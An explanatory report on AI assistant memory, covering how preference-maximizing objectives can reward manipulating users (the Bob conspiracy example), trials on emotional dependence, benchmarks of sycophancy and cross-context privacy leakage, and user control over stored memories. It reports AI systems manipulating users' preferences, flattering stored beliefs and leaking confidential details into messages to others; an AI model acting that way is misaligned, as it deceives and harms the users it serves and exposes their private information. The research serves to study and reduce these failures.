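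The instruction "satisfy the user's preferences" is clear only if one course of action is best according to all the preferences the user could come to have. Otherwise, the paper calls the problem normatively ambiguous. In its main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He gives 10 points to each step without them and −100 to a step with them. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to each further step with them. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30 points, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An assistant that maximizes the total, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore convert him.

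Diana's case has the same scores as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has started, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, so a formula that uses only these scores can't get both cases right.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

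| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The assistant gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob. |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, which leaves even more room for manipulation. |
| The person at the start | Old preferences become locked in, and the later person may be miserable. |
| The person as they would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly. |
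| The person at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter how their preferences develop | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing. |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Some manipulation pays off at once, as clickbait does. |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person for the worse. |
| Every version, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies. |

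An objective that judges outcomes by the user's initial preferences most closely matches a user model that fixes people to their past. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he loses interest. Updating the model from time to time may not help, because Bob will keep asking for more of the same. Serving initial preferences can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

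These toy examples, in which the preferences are known, prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Religion, illness and learning

Daniel, a hypothetical user, has asked an assistant for prayers and Bible readings for years and begins to doubt his faith. If the assistant serves his original preferences, it will keep answering his doubts as a believer would, but if it serves the preferences he ends up with, it has a reason to hurry him toward whichever view would leave him more content. Daniel as a believer and Daniel as a nonbeliever may each think the other is mistaken, so the only policy acceptable to both could be for the assistant to stay out of it. No one can know what he would have believed without the assistant, either, since he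 might have talked to a priest or a skeptical friend instead.

The immediate danger is that a note such as "practicing Christian" biases every answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that called for an objective answer while the memory contained a related belief or part of the user's identity. The median failure rate was 97%. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failures, so the everyday rate is presumably much lower. An assistant would serve Daniel better by answering his questions on their merits and treating neither his old faith nor his new doubts as settled.

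Recovery from illness is usually simpler. Someone who asked for short walks after an operation wanted to get better all along, so the earlier and later person agree, and the main risk is that the assistant misses the change. For example, an outdated health note could lead it to leave options like consulting out of its advice long after the person is well. An eating disorder is harder, because it can make a person reject meal plans they would later be grateful for. Most people would side with the recovered person, as they would with energetic Diana, but that relies on a judgment about health that a record of preferences doesn't contain.

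Teaching someone a skill is meant to influence them. A beginner on the guitar and the player they become can both endorse lessons that change their taste, so good teaching could pass even the strictest test in the table. But if the assistant chooses songs based on the learner's approval after each session, easy songs get good ratings, and the learner never gets a hard one or develops a taste for harder music. The programming tutor in Taipei avoided this problem by going by students' mastery instead.

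### Remedies

Expiry dates work best for preferences tied to a mood or a project. Hossain and colleagues' system sorts preferences into stable, contextual and temporary ones, and its confidence in each kind fades at a different rate. After nine days without confirmation, a stable preference keeps 91% of its weight, a contextual one 41% and a temporary one 1%. The whole system followed 83.5% of genuine changes in preference and accepted only 8.9% of false ones, far fewer than the memory that favored recent statements. However, its training and test conversations came from the same generator, and a simpler system trained on the same labels gave nearly as good answers. Even stable preferences would lose 97% of their weight after a year without confirmation, which would be wrong for a vegetarian who rarely mentions their diet. When a lasting preference expires, it would be better for the assistant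 to ask the user about it than to drop it.

Deliberate variety would solve Nadia's problem. If the assistant gave her a gentle answer in one session out of ten, then after 50 sessions she would have rated about five more of them and liked about four. The average for gentle answers would rise to 67% (four out of six), above the average for blunt ones. But users who really do dislike gentle answers would also get one every ten sessions. In the recommender model of Jiang and colleagues, random variety sometimes even sped up narrowing by helping the system find the items that most easily captured the user's interest. They suggest adding new items continually and limiting how often each one appears.

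When a user asks for advice, an assistant can add variety with one extra sentence that offers an option the profile wouldn't suggest. Asking the model to think first about whether it needs the profile is not enough. In PRISK, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91, but raised its recall of useful options only from 31% to 39%. An assistant could instead list the options without looking at the profile and then use the profile to rank them.

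Separate profiles keep a preference in the setting where it belongs. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants brief answers for a daily team meeting and detailed ones for a design review. Their system can restrict each preference to its own setting instead of letting one overwrite the other, and Claude's separate project memories could serve a similar purpose. But when a change affects a person's whole life, each profile has to be updated separately. If Victor had five profiles, each with the faster average, he would need seven contrary sessions in each, or 35 in all.

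The simplest remedy is to ask. Hossain and colleagues show that a question is worthwhile when

$$\kappa + \varepsilon < e$$

where $e$ is the lowest error rate the assistant could achieve without asking, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the user's reply is misleading, and $\kappa$ is the cost of the interruption, measured on the same scale. If the assistant would be wrong 20% of the time and replies are misleading 5% of the time, the question pays off as long as the interruption is less than 15% as bad as an error. Their system asks at most once in 12 interactions. The wording matters as well, because "Do you still want blunt answers?" invites agreement more than "How direct should I be?" does.

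Asking works for Victor, who knows he has come to dislike blunt answers. It doesn't settle what to do about Bob, because by the time the assistant asks, he will say he wants the conspiracy theories.

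## Emotional and practical dependence on an assistant that remembers

An assistant can change a user's preferences, including the wish to keep using it. An assistant that remembers someone's divorce and difficult manager from one day to the next may start to feel like a confidant. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, warns in its design advice that remembered details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds. The idea is plausible, but two research groups that randomly assigned people a chatbot with or without memory found little evidence for it.

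### Attachment, reliance and frequent use

Users who are emotionally attached to an assistant may feel that it understands them, confide in it and miss it when they can't use it. Practical reliance means counting on the assistant for tasks and decisions, for instance by acting on its advice without checking it. Neither is harmful in itself, but either becomes dependence when it displaces the user's own judgment or other people.

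Dependence on an assistant is separate from how often someone uses it. An accountant who asks about tax rules fifty times a day isn't dependent if she notices the assistant's mistakes and could do the work without it. A widower may be dependent even if he talks to an assistant for only ten minutes every evening, if he has stopped phoning his daughter. Memory could make either of them more dependent. The widower may prefer a chatbot that knows his wife's name to a neighbor who never met her, and the accountant may stop keeping her own notes on clients.

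Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, make a similar distinction for emotional support. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They avoid a threshold based on quantity alone, because someone would have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They also distinguish overreliance from harm, since either can occur without the other.

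Researchers studied 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behavior linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the histories, but visible harm in only 10.5%. The study did not compare people using an app with and without its memory feature, so it can't show how memory affects overreliance or harm. Many of the histories were also short. Among those with usable dates, half covered less than about two and a half hours.

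### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes and no longer enjoy them. Researchers take wanting without liking as a sign of dependence because pleasure no longer explains why the person continues.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for the same separation between liking and wanting in people who talked to a chatbot for four weeks. They measured liking by asking after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by asking once a week how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. They then sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell.

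| | Liked it more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more over time | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed the pattern associated with dependence. Some of them were probably in that group by chance, since each person gave only four weekly ratings of sadness. But the group was larger among people whose chatbot behaved like a friend. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used such a chatbot instead of a more distant one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

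Declining enjoyment is not worrying on its own, because novelty wears off in good friendships too. Kirk and colleagues were more concerned that people also felt less understood over the weeks, while their sadness at parting grew. However, most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending.

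### Four weeks with and without memory

The same trial provides the best evidence on memory. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, whether the conversations were about personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had memory. Chatbots with memory received summaries of the person's earlier conversations and an instruction to use them.

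The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to or subtract from the model's internal activity, to control the chatbot's manner. Adding it made the model joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and show interest in the user as a friend would, while subtracting it made the model formal and cold. The table shows each factor's average effect in points on a 0-to-100 scale, with a dash where the effect was not statistically significant.

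| How people saw the chatbot | Relationship-seeking | Personal topics | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | – | – |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 | – |
| Helpful | – | −4.3 | – |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| Seems conscious (AI in general) | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

The relationship-seeking chatbot also increased attachment. Compared with the distant versions, it raised people's sadness at parting by 6.0 points and their sense that it understood them by 10.3. Practical reliance, which meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice or using information from it, rose by only 2.7 points. Discussing personal topics raised reliance more, by 8.6 points, and that effect grew over the month.

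People responded best to a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot and less well to the strongest version. The typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to that moderate level. The appeal also faded over time, as people found the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the distant one in the first session but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

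Memory had little effect by comparison. Kirk and colleagues write that it improved some markers of the relationship, but it did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it did not affect people's emotional or social health. Memory did lead people to see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.5), though the average participant still considered it more of a tool.

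Participants noticed when the chatbot had memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot had none. But a warm manner created some of the same impression. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalized than those with a distant one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion of personalization may explain why real memory added so little.

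People may value memory without becoming attached. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) is a field study of a stress-management chatbot, one version of which remembered data from the user's wearable device. Participants with that version found it more personal, and one was glad not to have to explain much about how they felt. Some participants without it asked for a chatbot that could remember past conversations and find patterns in their stress. The group with memory wrote more about their bodies but did not use significantly more words for distress or emotion.

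Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 other people talk to the chatbot only once and answer questions a month later. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship, whereas a month of conversations raised it by 5.8 points. At the end of each study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye. After a month of conversations, 44% did so, and the odds of doing so were about twice those after a single conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or short study, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than the others. Still, repeated contact seems to have mattered more than what the chatbot remembered.

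The relationship-seeking chatbot put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but it didn't improve their emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, compared two kinds of personalization in a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and no personal information for a third.

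All three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate. The average closeness score was 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Memory also had no detectable effect on participants' confidence in their own abilities.

The trial tested practical reliance after the last session. Participants had to come up with unusual uses for a household object and could accept the chatbot's suggestions, some of which were impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Participants whose chatbot had memory accepted no more impossible suggestions than those without personalization, but they accepted about half a plausible suggestion more on average. They might have trusted the chatbot more, but this is weak evidence of overreliance because accepting a plausible suggestion is usually sensible.

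Participants whose chatbot had memory may also have revealed more about themselves. The number of personal disclosures in participants' messages rose in every group, but about 60% faster with memory than without personalization. Participants did not report that these conversations were more intimate. Perhaps they hadn't noticed that they were sharing more, or perhaps people tell more of a story to a chatbot that remembers how it began.

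The results on plausible suggestions and disclosure are both exploratory. The researchers did not register these tests in advance or correct them for the number of comparisons, so either result could be due to chance. Other exploratory results point away from dependence. After the study, people whose assistant had memory were less inclined than those whose assistant had no personalization to agree that seeking advice or care from chatbots is acceptable.

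The instruction to personalize may have had its own effects, as Jain and colleagues suspected in their study of flattery. After the first session, the memory group was less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization, even though there was nothing to remember yet and the two groups' chatbots differed only in their instructions.

The most worrying result is that participants whose chatbot had memory, and those whose chatbot had no personalization, had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice by the end of the trial. Participants whose chatbot had the survey profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The difference between them and the group without personalization was statistically significant for experts and just short of significance for friends.

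The researchers suggest that a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more human, while one with a large file on someone seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. This might explain the difference between the two personalized groups, but comfort also fell among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, so memory doesn't appear to have caused the decline. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a week of thinking about difficult relationships would have had the same effect without AI.

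### Studies that did not vary memory

Other studies often cited as evidence that chatbots create dependence provide less evidence about memory. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The paper's first version reported small differences between these groups after adjusting for time spent, but the revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

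People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and scored higher for emotional dependence, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the problems, since a person whose month is going badly may turn to a chatbot more often. The researchers did not vary memory, so the results also don't show whether it encouraged heavy use.

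The small group of heavy users may matter most when assessing emotional dependence. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Most users in the sample had fairly neutral or practical conversations, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. The paper concentrates on a voice mode that could use ChatGPT's memory, but it doesn't compare users who had memory on with those who had it off.

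A trial with the companion chatbot Replika is more reassuring. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they felt the activity had affected their relationships. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of respondents from the word-game group who said they had kept playing.

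Replika was therefore not very habit-forming for people who were paid to try it, but people who seek out a companion may respond differently. Participants who wanted company or support at the start tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano did not test a Replika without memory, but if memory makes a chatbot seem more like a friend, as in the four-week trial, it could affect people more if they are looking for a friend.

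### What short trials can miss

The two trials that varied memory make a large average effect over a few weeks unlikely. They can't rule out a small effect, one that takes longer to appear, or a large effect in a few people.

Total contact time was short. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to at most three hours and twenty minutes, spread over a month. The five sessions in the Google DeepMind trial took less than two hours. A heavy user could spend more time than that with an assistant in a weekend. The memories were also limited, because a summary of a few short chats contains far less than a profile built up over two years of work, illness and family trouble.

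The researchers also limited the topics of conversation. In the four-week trial, participants picked from a menu of topics, and in the five-day trial, the chatbot kept each day's conversation on a set topic. This makes the groups easier to compare, but it excludes the situation in which memory might matter most, when someone returns to the same problem they discussed the night before.

An average can also hide a large effect on a small share of users. Suppose memory raised attachment by 40 points in 1% of people and had no effect on anyone else. Among a hundred million users, it would affect a million people, but in a trial with 1,000 people in each group, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. The margin of error for the friend-or-tool question in the four-week trial was about 2.5 points, so a similar measure of attachment would almost certainly miss the effect.

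Attachment outside experiments can be much stronger. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research in which some users of Soulmate, a companion app, experienced its shutdown as the loss of a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. But they had lost the whole companion, so it's impossible to tell from their distress how much its memory had contributed.

Researchers have studied practical dependence even less. No trial covered here tested whether people become worse at remembering, planning or making decisions after an assistant has done these for them for months. The accountant who stopped keeping notes on her clients might score low on every measure of attachment and still be unable to work during an outage.

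### Lawsuits over dependence

Some families have blamed memory, among other features, for a relative's dependence on ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence, partly through a lasting memory that accumulated intimate details about users. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November and argued that the boy had misused ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

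Other cases make broader claims. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI over the safety of its products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tries to build dependency. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) describes Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News), a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

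A complaint gives one side's account, and the features it blames usually operated together. If a chatbot remembered a person's troubles, flattered them and was available all night, one case can't show how much the memory contributed. But these cases involve people in severe distress, and the trials were poorly suited to studying them. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout and gave them a button to stop a conversation and alert the researchers, as an ethical experiment should.

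## Personal information that surfaces in the wrong context

People who confide in an assistant often use the same assistant to write to their boss, landlord or bank. Suppose Ines tells her assistant that she has epilepsy and asks about the side effects of a new drug. A month later she asks it to draft an email to her manager about swapping a shift, and it writes that her epilepsy medication has been making her tired. That is true and might persuade the manager, but Ines never meant her employer to find out. This is cross-context leakage, in which information from one setting appears in another where it doesn't belong.

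### Privacy without secrecy

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. By this standard, called contextual integrity, Ines kept her right to privacy even though she had told her doctor, her sister and the assistant. The paper was mainly about surveillance in public places, where recording people with a camera can violate their privacy even though what it captures is no secret.

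In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) describes these norms in terms of the people involved (the subject, sender and recipient), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes. For example, when someone applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau sends the applicant's credit report to a bank with the applicant's signed permission. Sending the same report to the applicant's employer, or to the bank without permission, would violate the norm. Nissenbaum also rejects the common idea that privacy is simply control over one's information, because control is only one possible condition among others, such as confidentiality and a legal duty to disclose.

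In Ines's email, the subject and the type of information are the same as in her earlier chat. But the recipient is now her manager, and she had mentioned her epilepsy only to get medical advice.

Now suppose the manager offers Ines a job driving a forklift, and she asks the assistant to write an acceptance. This time the assistant should take her epilepsy into account, because a seizure at the wheel could kill someone. Nissenbaum would judge a new flow of information by its effects on the people involved, on general values such as fairness, and on the purposes of the setting. Safety is one purpose of workplace rules, so telling the employer may be justified here even though it wasn't for a shift swap. The assistant still doesn't have to mention the epilepsy in the email. It can first ask Ines whether her doctor has cleared her to drive, which shares the information only with the person who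 supplied it. An assistant that never used health information in work requests would avoid the embarrassing email, but it would also fail to raise this safety concern.

### Why models leak

A memory system may store only "User has epilepsy" and leave out that Ines said it in confidence, which a friend would probably remember. The system then places this note in the same input as her job title and her request, and the model has to infer who may be told what.

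Retrieval by similarity doesn't help, because it matches memories by topic without checking whether the recipient should see them. For example, a request to explain tiredness at work closely matches a note about a drug that causes tiredness.

Instructions can also encourage models to mention what they have retrieved. A ChatGPT memory template from September 2025 described memories as knowledge that "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Training may add to the problem. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer sensitive details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

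### The PersistBench results

PersistBench, in which stored beliefs made most models sycophantic, also tests for leakage between contexts, which Pulipaka and colleagues call cross-domain leakage. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent memories and a matching question, then produce variations. They used a search algorithm to find the variations that caused the most failures in three models, and checked the best ones on three others. They then added harmless memories, for an average of ten per case, and reviewed every case by hand. The benchmark has 200 cases for leakage, 200 for sycophancy and 100 in which the model should use a memory.

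A judge model scored answers from 18 models. For leakage and sycophancy, each model answered each case three times and failed it if any answer was bad. The table shows failure rates for the eight commercial models.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
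| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The ten open models came from the Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM families. Their leakage rates ranged from 17.5% for Llama 3.3 70B to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, and their sycophancy rates ranged from 82% to 100%. Neither larger size nor reasoning reliably reduced failures.

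GPT-4o leaked little personal information, partly because it seldom used memories. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and nearly always used a memory when it should, so a model can keep leaks low without ignoring memories.

In many leaks, the question shared a broad theme or a phrase with an unrelated memory. Models also applied the user's traits to other people mentioned in the question. Memories about education leaked into health questions especially often, with a failure rate of 61%.

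The researchers searched for failures, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. When they randomly swapped memories between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The answers in PersistBench also go to the user, who already knows the information. A stray reference to someone's school days in an answer about their health is annoying and may distort the advice, but it doesn't reveal the information to anyone else.

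### Messages to other people

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models share only the information a task requires when they write messages for users. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 personal details, and had models write to recipients such as doctors, landlords and loan officers. The same detail could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.

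GPT-5 judged whether each detail was appropriate to share from the standpoint of someone very protective of their privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers scored only the details on which all three agreed, so the violations are fairly clear-cut. In one message, a model told a landlord that the user's nursing license had been suspended. In others, models gave a human resources department a divorce case number and told an emergency room about a withheld bonus.

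The violation rate is the share of details that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, across all tasks and five drafts of each. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that the model included. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, 43.9%. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25.1% and completeness of 56.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 had 44.4% and 59.1%, and Qwen-3 32B had 69.1% and 57.6%.

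These violation rates are high partly because they count the worst of many drafts. If one draft has a probability $p$ of revealing a detail, the chance that at least one of $n$ drafts reveals it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each draft has a one in a thousand chance of revealing personal information in the wrong context, the chance that at least one of 200 drafts does so is 18%. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% only when the model wrote five drafts of each task. A user who checks one email may therefore see nothing wrong, but small risks add up for someone who has an assistant write most of their messages.

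Models often chose the right kind of information but included too much of it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14.3% of those it should have withheld. Telling the model to share as little as possible reduced violations but also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed. In the one pair of models that Mireshghallah and colleagues compared, reasoning reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

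Newer models seem to do better, though the comparison is rough. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reran the test and found violation rates of 2.6% for GPT-5.5 and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the original labels were not public, so *PrivacyAlign* used GPT-5.5 to create new ones, which probably favored that model.

In *Capable but Careless* (2026), 12 of 15 assistants that operate a user's apps leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. Countermeasures reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the assistants more useful.

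### Facts the user never stated

An assistant can also reveal something the user never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a program code in another. In a third, the user finds a public directory that lists the code as a counseling program at a named clinic. None of these facts is sensitive alone, but together they show where and when the user will get counseling. The assistant might then mention the counseling in a packing list.

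The researchers wrote 288 cases like this and tested six memory systems with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Depending on the memory system, the model stated the full sensitive fact in at least two of three answers in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When given the complete conversations instead, it did so in 22.9% of cases. Memory systems usually reduced the risk, often because they had lost or failed to retrieve some of the clues. But each system also led to disclosures in some cases where the complete conversations did not.

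In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that linked records but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with the memory system MemGPT and from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem. Part of the risk therefore came from the links between records, which a filter that checks each record for sensitive words would miss. The cases were synthetic, and the largest of the seven models tested had 31 billion parameters. A stronger model might make more of these connections, but it might also be better at withholding them.

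An assistant can reveal something about a fact without stating it. According to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), routine text can give an observer clues about which memories were in the model's input. Inferences can also be wrong, and it would be about as bad for Ines if her manager read about an illness she doesn't have.

### Keeping memories apart

The most reliable way to keep a memory out of an email is to keep it out of the model's input. If Ines discusses her health in one Claude project and her job in another, the project memories stay separate. But she has to repeat anything Claude needs in both, and in the work project Claude can't warn her about the forklift.

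A shared memory avoids repetition, but information can leak through it. *PiSAs* (2026) tested groups of agents working for several users, with private and shared memories. Memory made their work more complete, by 14 to 25 percentage points. But violations of the rules about who may see what rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, mostly because of what the agents wrote to memory.

Labeling memories is a milder form of separation. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped memories under headings such as "health" and "finance" instead of giving the model a single list. On PersistBench, the best version reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, from a baseline of 56.2%. It also made the models slightly better at using helpful memories, but sycophancy stayed near 95%.

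A heading gives only the topic of a memory. To apply Nissenbaum's norms, the system would also need to record whom the user told and for what purpose. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking whether a memory is meant for a given audience before the model receives it. That should stop the leak in the shift-swap email, but strictly restricting each memory to its original setting would also block the forklift warning. Labeling records individually also does little to prevent inference, since the appointment date and the program code would each look harmless on its own.

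Stricter retrieval can eliminate leakage, but it can also keep models from using helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories that closely matched the question, average leakage fell from 50% to 0%, but models failed to properly use a helpful memory 97% of the time, up from 20%. Having another model choose the memories was a better compromise. Leakage fell to 31%, and these failures rose from 19% to 27%.

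Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested a similar check on messages to other people. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote 729 messages using several memory systems, including the researchers' own, MilaMem. In one version, a language model examined each retrieved memory and withheld sensitive information unless the task clearly required it.

| Memory | Messages with a leak | Helpful | Helpful and free of leaks |
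|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with check | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The check nearly halved the share of messages with a leak and made only a few more messages unhelpful, but almost a third still leaked. It also accepts or rejects each memory as a whole, so it can't pass on Ines's work schedule if the same note mentions her seizures.

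Checking the finished message can catch facts that the model has pieced together. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a second model that deleted or blocked unsuitable text prevented nearly all disclosures without lowering the share of tasks completed. But that model was told what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself. Giving the assistant only one memory also eliminated disclosures with A-Mem, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.1% to 13.2%.

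Temporary chats neither use nor add to memory, so they lose the most of its benefits. The closest comparison in Goel and colleagues' results is the model without memory, which hardly ever leaked personal information but wrote a helpful message only a third of the time. It still produced more messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than any memory system without a check. The difficulty for users is knowing when to open a temporary chat. Ines would have to open one before she first mentions her epilepsy, or remember to use one whenever she writes to her manager.

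## What users can see, correct and delete

Ines wouldn't need a temporary chat if she could find and delete the note about her epilepsy before writing to her manager. CJR counted five uses of "You're in control" in OpenAI's documentation on memory. How much control users have depends on who writes the record and who can read or erase it.

### Who writes the record

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and researchers can study real memories when users donate those copies. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users who had requested and donated their data. Most lived in Europe and about a third in the United States. The histories of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in total.

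The researchers searched the messages that led to these entries for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request, so ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search misses some requests, but it would have to miss hundreds to change this conclusion. The result is surprising because OpenAI now says its early saved memories usually depended on an explicit instruction.

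GPT-4o then labeled the contents of the entries and found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them. That definition covers any information about an identifiable person, including a name, so it is broader than CJR's term, "sensitive data". The law gives extra protection to "special categories" such as health and religion, which appeared in 7% of entries. Even so, about a third of users had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time in a sample of 100.

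About 52% of the entries described something psychological, most often a wish or a goal. One recorded a user's fear of failure when making career decisions.

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said. This measure is lenient because it counts wording shared with the user's messages and with earlier memories, most of which ChatGPT wrote. In a more direct test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some memories looked unsupported only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

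All these entries predate OpenAI's June 2026 memory system, which works in the background, so users presumably initiate even less of what it records.

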